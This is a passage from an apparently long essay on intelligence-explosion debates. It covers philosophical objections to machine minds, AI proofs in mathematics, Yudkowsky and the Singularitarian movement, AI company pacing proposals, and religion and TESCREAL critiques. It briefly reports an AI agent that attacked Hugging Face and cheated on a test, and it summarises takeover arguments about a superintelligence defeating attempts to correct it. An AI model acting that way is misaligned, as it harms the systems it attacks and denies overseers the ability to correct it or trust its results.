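AI companies already have much of the information that could settle these questions. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If software progress kept speeding up while the number of researchers and computers stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the loop sustains itself. If progress slowed whenever the supply of computers stopped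 growing, that would confirm the bottlenecks Thorstad describes.

Experiments could give cleaner answers than historical data, because people, computers and software have usually improved together. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and comparing how many useful ideas each group finds. Companies could also test whether ideas that work in small models still work in large ones. Only a handful could run that test at full scale, because it would require training a model as large as the best that exist.

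## Whether machines can have the intelligence and minds the vision needs

Estimates of how fast machines could improve themselves assume that machines can do original research, and several philosophers have denied that they can. Other critics accept that machines may excel at many tasks but deny that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers could keep raising. Still others think a machine could do everything people do without understanding or feeling anything. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree more about philosophy than about technology, and that one of their main disputes is whether non-biological intelligence is possible. But some of the philosophical objections imply predictions that people can now check.

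### Whether machines can match human competence

In 1957 the American computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought researchers like Simon were extrapolating from easy early successes. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

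Dreyfus mainly argued that know-how cannot be written down as a list of facts and rules, because each rule would need further rules about when to apply it. The AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to symbols, but a good driver rarely consults rules. She sees what to do because she has a body, cares about things and grew up among other people. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* gives the example of recognising strawberries. A programmer can write rules about redness, dimples and conical shapes, or show a machine many strawberries until it can pick them out for itself.

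Rule-based AI did stall, and engineers succeeded by training networks on examples. *AI prediction case study 2*, an analysis of Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the field, concludes that computer scientists should at least have accepted that he might be partly right. But in the 1980s Dreyfus and his brother also doubted that networks modelled on the brain could generalise as people do without a human body and culture. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus still thought a machine would need a detailed model of our kind of body, with its needs, pleasures and pains. Today's language models learned mostly from text and have no such body. Dreyfus was right that rules would not be enough, but he underestimated how much a machine could learn without living a human life.

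The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989, based a different objection on a theorem by Kurt Gödel. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, one can construct a statement *G* that is true exactly when *F* cannot prove it. If *F* could prove *G*, it would prove something false, so *F* cannot prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true. Lucas and Penrose argued that if a mathematician's reasoning were the work of a computer program, everything the program could ever prove would form such a system *F*. The mathematician can construct *G* and see that it is true, which the program cannot do. They concluded that the mathematician is not a program.

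The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that *G* is true. She knows this only if she knows that *F* is consistent, and *F* can itself prove that *if* it is consistent, *G* is true. A program that captured all of someone's mathematical reasoning would be enormous, and nobody could tell by looking whether it was consistent. Experts have missed contradictions even in much simpler systems. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years building one such system, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

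Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a third argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They think engineers could match human intelligence only with an adequate mathematical model of the system that produces it. But a person's brain and body form a complex system whose parts keep changing how they interact, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next. Mathematicians cannot model such systems well enough, and a program trained on past data will fail when something new happens. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines will never master human language.

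But a machine can behave like a system without being able to predict what that system will do. A weather model can simulate realistic weather even though it cannot predict whether it will rain in Leeds three months from now. Similarly, a chatbot can hold a sensible conversation with someone without being able to predict what that person will say next. The argument is more of a problem for uploading, because an upload has to behave like one particular person.

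Mathematics offers the clearest test of these objections, because proofs are hard to find and a computer can check them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often were solved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. On 6 October OpenAI also published solutions or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely, and that each took about as much computing as three hours' use of OpenAI's best subscription service.

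Only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which can take less insight than general proofs. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human mathematicians' results over the past decade.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved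 math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge chose the general approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Yudkowsky, whom thezvi also quotes, explains why this result is better evidence than the earlier ones. For decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the problem that would show how far AI had come, whereas the famous problems AI solved earlier may just have happened to be easy for machines.

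Mathematicians also find originality in the results. The German mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts, in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), that a favourite trick of his had turned up in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two almost unrelated problems. The Israeli computer scientist Amnon Shashua said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used to settle Valiant's hypothesis, a 1979 question about the limits of computation.

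The theorem Simon predicted therefore arrived about sixty years late. The results also count against Penrose's broader view that mathematicians make discoveries through an insight no computer could have, since a computer without it should have got stuck on the hardest problems. They do not refute the argument from Gödel, because a computer could in principle find any Lean proof by trying every possible proof in order of length, so Gödel's theorem never ruled out a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis. Perhaps human minds can still do something that no program can, but the most difficult mathematics evidently does not require it.

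Dreyfus's point about bodily know-how also still holds, because proving theorems does not test whether a machine could look after a toddler. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure proves little, since physicists have failed at the same task for decades. But theories in physics must also agree with experiments, which take time however clever the theorist is.

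### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Before the proof, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American, in *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. If one existed, he said, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". He seems to have assumed that such a machine would be far ahead of people at nearly everything, which current AI is not. Bostrom, quoted by The Week, compares working with it to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because it does not keep learning from experience.

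Riemer and Peter, the Sydney professors who reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence, think people imagine one because chatbots talk like us. This also affects how people see the AI agent that attacked Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter regard the attack as a failure of OpenAI's security, not a sign of an emerging superintelligence. Security did fail, but the agent still needed considerable skill to exploit that failure.

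A single scale of intelligence can be useful even if it leaves a lot out. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why IQ scores have predictive value. AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, so researchers can combine the results into an index. But the index covers only what the benchmarks measure. Logan and Braga argue in *AI and the Singularity* (2020) that believers in a Singularity reduce intelligence to logic and computation and ignore curiosity, intuition, desire, wisdom and humour.

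Logan and Braga conclude that AI will never entirely replace human intelligence. Their main example is the first detection of gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. Software at one of the detectors had rejected the signal because of a glitch, and scientists found it only because one of them, Reed Essick, went back through the data by hand. The example shows that scientists were right to distrust that program, but one program's mistake isn't evidence of what all future programs will be able to do.

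The French AI researcher François Chollet made a better argument in a 2017 essay. He wrote that no brain is intelligent by itself, because intelligence develops through a particular body and environment and suits the problems they pose. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control the eight arms. Most of what people need to solve hard problems is outside their heads, in books, tools and institutions, which is why people with exceptional IQs seldom achieve exceptional things. Making one artificial brain cleverer would therefore achieve little unless its surroundings improved too.

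Yudkowsky replied that humans evolved on the savannah and still walked on the Moon, so a mind can be general enough for places its ancestors never saw. An AI can also start from the books and software that people have already produced.

In 2019 Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, two students who reach the same standard at chess, one in a month and the other in ten years, are equally skilled but not equally intelligent. Likewise, an AI that has practised on millions of problems may be a superb mathematician without being especially intelligent. This matters for forecasting because companies can use computing power to produce skill only where practice is plentiful and a machine can check the answers. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work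 for anything people can definitely test, and he fears that this includes making better AI.

In 2016 the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh gave six reasons to doubt that AI's intelligence will grow at a runaway pace, although he expects it to surpass human intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), a computer scientist in Louisville, answers each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He had made much the same points as Walsh a year before Walsh did, but he leans towards expecting a Singularity.

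| Walsh's argument | Yampolskiy's answer |
|---|---|
| Speed is not intelligence: a dog that thought faster still could not play chess | With thousands of years of training it might, and nobody has done the experiment |
| Human intelligence is nothing special, so passing it need not set anything off | It is special, because a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can |
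| Being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability | A superintelligence would be better than people at everything, including AI research |
| Returns may diminish, so endless improvements could add up to a limited gain | Shrinking gains can also add up without limit |
| Physics limits what any mind can do | The limits may be too far away to matter |
| No amount of intelligence can solve an unsolvable problem | A superintelligence would not need to solve those |

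The answer about human intelligence is too broad, because it would also apply to a 1980s home computer. With unlimited time and memory, that computer could compute anything a modern one can, yet nobody expected it to start an intelligence explosion. The answer about diminishing returns is mathematically correct, since a sum such as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. But that sum needs about 272 million terms to pass 20, so a machine that improved in this way would soon appear to have stopped improving.

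The replies about physics and unsolvable problems are stronger, because a machine can be far more capable than people without being able to do everything. Some tasks have a limit that is easy to reach. For example, computer scientists have solved draughts, so no superintelligence will ever play it better than their program. But we are nowhere near the limit in curing cancer or designing computers. Yampolskiy concedes that the distinction between doing a task and improving at it is probably the best objection, since his answer assumes that a machine's intelligence can be improved.

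An intelligence explosion does not require a single scale of intelligence. But a cure for ageing might require good judgement about experiments on living bodies, and a machine could get better at AI research without improving in that judgement.

### Whether machines understand or feel anything

In 1980 Searle, who also doubted that uploads would be conscious, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People push questions in Chinese under the door. He cannot read them, but the rules tell him which shapes to copy out in response. His answers look as if a native speaker wrote them, though he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing he does not do in the room, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

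The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and apply them in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. But his head might now contain two sets of thoughts. Asked in English, he might say that he has never been to Beijing, while the answers in Chinese describe a childhood there.

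Chalmers develops this reply in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He starts with the brain of a Chinese speaker and imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny demon that does its job. Then a single demon takes over all the jobs, running from place to place and noting the state of every neuron on slips of paper. The pattern of causes and effects stays the same. If gradual replacement preserves consciousness, as Chalmers argues about uploading, somebody in this system still understands Chinese, although the demon does not. Searle in his room is like the demon, so his failure to understand Chinese does not show that the whole system lacks understanding.

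Searle also argued more directly that programs consist only of symbols, and that symbols alone cannot produce meaning. Chalmers parodies this argument with a recipe, which also consists only of symbols. Symbols alone cannot make anything crumbly, but a cook who follows the recipe can still produce a crumbly cake. A running program is likewise a physical process with effects of its own. Searle would say that a computer only simulates thinking, and that a simulated storm gets no one wet. But a simulated calculation does give the answer, and philosophers disagree about whether thinking is more like a storm or a calculation.

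Chalmers shows that the Chinese room does not prove Searle's conclusion. But his own argument covers only systems that reproduce the organisation of a brain in fine detail, which language models do not. People cannot settle the matter by asking a chatbot either, because a model trained on human writing will have learned to talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

### What depends on machine consciousness

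Searle's objection doesn't affect the Riemann proof, which is correct whether or not Claude understood it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. If Searle is right, the proof existed for a time without anyone fully understanding it.

The same reasoning applies to danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and answer that this is "between you and your dictionary". Its opponents lose either way. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett feared that people would hand over control of civilisation to machines that do not think, one sensible step at a time, long before any superintelligence arrived.

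The Hinternet, an online magazine, argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that consciousness and real wants matter "predictively", and that much of their argument makes sense only if machines are going to become conscious. It accuses AI's prophets of retreating from the prediction that machines will develop malign intentions to the claim that intentions are irrelevant.

This would be a strong objection if some dangerous behaviour were impossible without consciousness. One candidate is pursuing a goal for years and in new situations, as people do when they care about something. But engineers can test whether a machine keeps pursuing a goal after they block its first attempt without having a theory of consciousness. The agent that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to cheat on a test, and nobody had to establish that it wanted anything before treating it as a threat. Consciousness might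 still affect the danger indirectly. For example, people might hesitate to switch off a machine they believed could suffer, and a machine that could feel might care about the feelings of others.

Consciousness matters far more to anyone who hopes that digital minds will populate the future. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and calls it "a Disneyland without children". It might contain trillions of uploads that described their lives as blissful, but if they felt nothing, their lives would be worth nothing on Pearce's view, or on any other view that values lives only for how they feel. Someone who values knowledge or beauty that nobody experiences could disagree, but few transhumanists want to be uploaded for that reason.

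A pessimist, by contrast, would consider such a world as harmless as an empty planet if no one in it could feel, because then no one could suffer. Metzinger fears that the machines will be conscious and miserable, while the transhumanist fears that they will seem happy without being conscious.

Transhumanists could not reduce the risk that uploads lack consciousness by making more of them. Suppose that a trillion uploads could replace ten billion people, and that there is a 50 per cent chance that uploads are conscious. The expected number of conscious lives would be 500 billion, fifty times as many as before. But the uploads would all work in the same way, so either all of them would be conscious or none would, and there would be a 50 per cent chance that no conscious beings remained. Transhumanists could avoid that risk and keep most of the benefit by creating the uploads while also maintaining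 a biological population.

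## The Singularitarian movement: its split over danger and the charge that it is a religion

Singularitarians set out to create superintelligence and share its benefits with everyone. They have since split over whether anyone could build it without killing everybody. Yudkowsky, who wrote the movement's principles, has at different times led both sides.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

As a teenager, Yudkowsky borrowed a book by Vinge from the library and read that minds greater than ours would take the world beyond human understanding. In a later post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he remembers thinking that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He soon published an essay on the subject. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), the message announcing the essay, gave its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

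Yudkowsky defended this haste in his *Principles*. He thought that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence should come first because it could at least have a conscience. He also argued that waiting would condemn many living people to die of old age, and he wanted his four grandparents, all still alive, to survive. He compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres, and he opposed bans because rogue states and terrorists would continue the work in secret.

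In *SITE*, an announcement posted on New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to reach the Singularity by 2010 through open-source AI, provided that work started soon. He wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that he intended to spend his life making this future real. That year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

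Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligent machine would also be supremely ethical. In 2001 he still meant to build one, but he now thought its makers would have to design it to be ethical. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his paper from that year, describes how they might do so.

He changed his mind in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls realising that his 1997 designs, as far as they made sense at all, would have killed everyone. He had always admitted there was a risk, but only as a teenager without a seat belt admits that cars crash. Deep down, he had believed that "the Future was indestructible". Now he saw that even the most careful project in the world could fail because it might still not be careful enough. He decided nobody should proceed until they knew it was safe.

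Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who solved the safety problem first was unlikely to win the race. Yudkowsky had already addressed this argument in his post. He had used it himself, and he thought it appealed to researchers because they could vividly imagine a rival beating them but not their own mistake killing six billion people.

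The institute's description of its work changed too. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. On his own website, Yudkowsky told readers to forget the word "Singularity" because it had picked up "unsavory connotations". The institute dropped the word in 2013, mainly because it had sold its annual conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. Under its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2013), it explained that researchers had also said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a "partisan" name. Its stated mission, to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, stayed the same.

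In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) summarises the case. Engineers train today's AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot predict or control the systems well. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat any attempt to correct it, so people would get only one chance to get its goals right. Soares therefore wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence. The book reached a wide audience, and Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) mentions that members of the US Congress and the House of Lords have cited it.

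### What Yudkowsky and Soares still hope for

This is forecast pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that humanity should build superintelligence "someday", once people understand it far better. They address readers who share their hopes as "fellow technophiles", and they think a civilisation locked for ever into twenty-first-century values would be "outright dystopian". They would like the universe to contain many kinds of minds, including artificial ones.

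They fear that a badly made superintelligence would fill it with something worthless. In a parable, Soares imagines a machine that kills everyone and then covers galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are extremely complicated and no two are alike, but nobody is conscious to watch them. Benatar would condemn the killing but would not regret the absence of conscious life afterwards, which Soares considers a large part of the tragedy.

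Yudkowsky also still has some hope for enhancement. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of a panel held that January, he thinks many people start out friendly, and that others could check whether they stayed friendly as they became more intelligent. For example, a hundred very cautious uploads could alter one member of the group and watch what happened.

A few people still use the movement's old name. The British futurist David Wood puts "singularitarian" on his business card, as he explains in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. But he too warns, in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, that the change will probably be "profoundly bad" if people do not pay attention to it.

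### Those who want to go faster

The panel reunited Yudkowsky with three other leading members of the old Extropian mailing list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who calls himself a hardline supporter of AI, reports that Max More stressed the danger of *not* building advanced AI, since without it everyone now alive will die of ageing. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, thought several imperfect layers of protection might be enough. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. The futurist Natasha Vita-More said that the panellists had known each other for decades but were "not aligned".

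Yudkowsky told them that they disagreed about facts and predictions, not about values. More's argument, which is almost the one Yudkowsky made in 2000, shows why this matters. About 55 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths once it arrived. With 8.3 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. During a fifty-year delay, about 2.7 billion people would die, so the delay would have to reduce that risk by about 33 points.

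Yudkowsky thinks extinction is very likely on the present course, so he could accept even the fifty years. Someone who put the danger at 5 per cent could justify at most seven or eight years of delay, even if waiting removed the danger completely. They could reach these different conclusions while valuing life and progress in the same way. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for caution. It also leaves out More's worry that only a worldwide authoritarian government could enforce a ban.

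Other people who favour speed do have different values. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, since humans had replaced earlier species. They also quote a newspaper account of an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life.

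The "effective accelerationists", an online movement that began in 2022, think people should build more powerful AI as fast as they can. Some of them regard the spread of intelligence through the universe as a natural process that nobody should restrain. The American investor Marc Andreessen wants speed for humanity's sake. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) says that slowing AI would cost lives, and that preventable deaths caused in this way are a form of murder. His argument is the same as More's but leaves out the uncertainty. If there is a real chance that AI will kill everyone, slowing it down may also prevent deaths.

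### What the AI companies say about pace

By late 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were also calling for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has much in common with the transhumanists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father had died of an illness a few years before a cure arrived. But he thought AI's abilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

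Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and make the model behave more reliably as intended. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the state of the art to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend.

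Such a wait would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. If each generation took a month and made AI 10 per cent more capable, 49 generations would take about four years. Adding 14 days to each would stretch this to about six years, and adding 90 days to about sixteen. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models during the wait.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," Altman wrote, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits could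 rise as confidence in the safeguards and human abilities grew, so human enhancement would be one way to allow more capable machines. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

The critics disagree about whether these proposals do too little or too much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and wants companies to pause while governments negotiate an international agreement. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to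 race by racing itself, and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

From the other side, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He complains that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. He also expects that the largest companies would write the rules and use them to keep out competitors.

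Amodei and Altman have accepted part of the warning Yudkowsky gave in 2008, but not his conclusion. Their companies are still trying to build more capable AI, and one of Amodei's main reasons is still that others will build it first. The September pause and the January delay slowed the companies in a close race, which makes their concern more believable than a statement alone would, but each company decided for itself how long to wait.

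### The comparison with religion

The charge that Singularitarians have founded a religion is nearly as old as the movement. In December 1996, two weeks after announcing his essay, Yudkowsky was defending it in an online thread called "Singularity-worship". Another participant had asked how he could be so sure, when the growth of intelligence might level off. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod later popularised the phrase "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan cited Yudkowsky and a leading geneticist who believes in the Resurrection as examples of clever people with beliefs he found preposterous.

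Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, made the comparison carefully in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He read popular books by roboticists and AI researchers, including Moravec and Kurzweil, alongside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both groups of writers feel out of place in the present world. They expect a perfect one to replace it soon and to live there in new bodies that do not decay.

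| Christian belief | Singularitarian counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The end times | The Singularity | People would bring it about, and might fail |
| Resurrection | Uploading, or revival after freezing | Works only if enough of the brain survives |
| Eternal life | A life without ageing or disease | Accidents could still end it |
| An all-powerful God | Superintelligence | People would make it, and it might not care about them |

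In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the British philosopher John Gray finds the same hope in Leonid Krasin, a Soviet engineer who believed that science would one day raise the dead and tried to preserve Lenin's body by refrigeration. Gray puts Kurzweil in this tradition, and thinks faith in human progress is left over from Christianity. If he is right, the charge of being religious applies to many people besides Singularitarians, including most liberals and socialists.

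The anthropologist Abou Farman did fieldwork among American cryonicists and other people who hope to defeat death. In *On Not Dying* (2020), he argues that their hopes grew out of secular culture and are not simply an old religion in disguise. In his account, modern science took away the soul and the afterlife without giving people another way to come to terms with death, and these "immortalists" turned to science to fill the gap.

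Whichever history is correct, a resemblance to religion does not show that a claim is false. The prophet Isaiah promised that the blind would see, and surgeons now restore the sight of millions of people with cataracts. People have always wanted to escape blindness, illness and death, so prophets and engineers naturally promise some of the same things. The engineers' promises should be judged by whether they can keep them. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in his *Principles*, writing that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic.

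A better reason for suspicion would be that believers ignore evidence and defer to a prophet. The evidence for this is mixed. Yudkowsky publicly abandoned the belief he had planned to base his life's work on, and people close to the movement argue about how far to trust him, as in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But he went from great confidence that the Singularity would go well to great confidence that it would kill everyone. When Sandberg suggested at the panel that layered protection might be enough, Yudkowsky answered that his book was not called "it might maybe possibly kill you".

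Amodei has made this complaint about some people who share his worries, warning in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) against thinking about AI's risks "in a quasi-religious way". He may be right about how some people think, but a person can believe something for bad reasons and still be correct. Critics still have to answer the arguments about training methods and goals, whatever the temperament of the people who make them.

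### What the comparison can explain

The comparison with religion is more useful for explaining why people join. The American essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn left a Bible college when she lost her faith, and later became absorbed in one of Kurzweil's books. In a 2017 essay, she describes realizing that it offered much of what she had given up, including a body that would never die and a history with a direction. Yudkowsky's memory of reading Vinge is also much like a conversion story, though his account of 2002, when his "last trust broke", is more like a loss of faith.

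The fear of death might also explain why people attach dates to the Singularity. Believers who expect the end of the world often expect to live to see it, and the writer Kevin Kelly has suggested that people who forecast the Singularity tend to place it just within their own lifetimes. Kurzweil's date is 2045, the year he would turn 97. But in 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern. Over a third of the predictions put it about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. A date in that range is near enough to interest readers but too far away for anyone to check soon, so it could tempt any forecaster, whether or not they fear death.

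The comparison with religion cannot explain why the technology improves, because a longing for eternal life does not make AI models better at their tasks. Studying believers also cannot show whether returns to research effort are high enough for an intelligence explosion. The comparison fits hope and fear equally well, since religions have both a heaven and a hell, so it gives no reason to prefer Kurzweil's forecast to Yudkowsky's, or either of them to a less dramatic future.

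Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, was more concerned about what the belief does to people now. In a 2010 New York Times article, he called it a new religion among engineers. He thought that people who treat programs as thinking beings will lower their standards for what counts as thought and trust a program's recommendations over their own judgement. He also thought they forget the people whose work makes the programs possible. A translation program, for example, depends on enormous numbers of translations by people who usually receive neither credit nor payment.

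Nobody had to lower their standards for this year's mathematical proofs, because a computer either accepts or rejects them. But Lanier's point about credit and payment doesn't depend on how capable the machines are, and it arguably becomes more important as they improve, because companies earn more from what the machines learned from people.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres regard these beliefs as an ideology that serves the powerful. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in *First Monday* in 2024, they group transhumanism with Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a modern movement that looks forward to spreading minds through space. The Rationalists are a community formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to work out how to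 do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists think that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that the seven share many founders, funders and aims, and that all of them descend from the eugenics of the early twentieth century. The evidence for some connection is good. Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism, was a eugenicist. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. In a well-known paper, also from 2023, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in one of OpenAI's models. Gebru and Torres point out that the paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement that also defended claims about racial differences in IQ.

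Sharing origins with eugenics does not refute transhumanism. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics because they wanted to study heredity and improve the human stock, yet correlation is still useful. A critic can use origins to decide where to look for errors, for example in the idea that intelligence is a single scale, but there are good objections to that idea regardless of who first held it. The moral question is also partly separate from origins, because the worst eugenicists used the state to sterilise people against their will, whereas Bostrom and Pearce want parents to choose. A critic can reply that millions of free choices could still leave fewer disabled people in the world and less respect for those who remained, but that objection is about consequences and does not depend on transhumanism's link to Huxley.

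Members of the supposed bundle object that it joins people who disagree about nearly everything. Oliver Habryka, who runs the Rationalists' main website, said that he had never met a cosmist. The writer Ozy Brennan argues that Torres treats separate movements as one and takes thought experiments out of context. The sociologist James Hughes, who hoped that technology could help Buddhists train their minds, has called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory. The movements share people and money, as Yudkowsky's career shows, but they have no common programme. Andreessen thinks that slowing AI is a form of murder, Soares thinks that failing to stop it would kill everyone, and many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets.

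The claim about power is the most important part of the charge. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Sirius, Torres explains that people used to think the worst thing about human extinction was that everyone would die, but writers on "existential risk" made the loss of all future lives seem far worse. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if the future could hold 10 million billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives on average. On that reasoning, a billionaire with a speculative plan to protect the future could claim to be doing more good than someone who saved a country from famine.

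The calculation is dangerous because people can claim to have changed the risk by an amount too small for anyone to measure. But the case for taking AI's dangers seriously does not depend on it. If there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone now alive, the expected toll is over 400 million deaths, without counting future people.

Warnings about the far future also do not always help the companies. Amodei and Altman cite the dangers of AI as a reason for careful people to build it, which suits their businesses, and Le Pogam shares the suspicion that regulation would protect the biggest firms. But Yudkowsky and Soares cite the same dangers to argue for shutting down such research altogether. Torres and Gebru could answer that even the fiercest opponents of AI advertise how powerful it will be and distract people from the harm it already does, such as biased decisions and badly paid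 work. Gebru has described the quarrel as a secular religion that sells both utopia and apocalypse.

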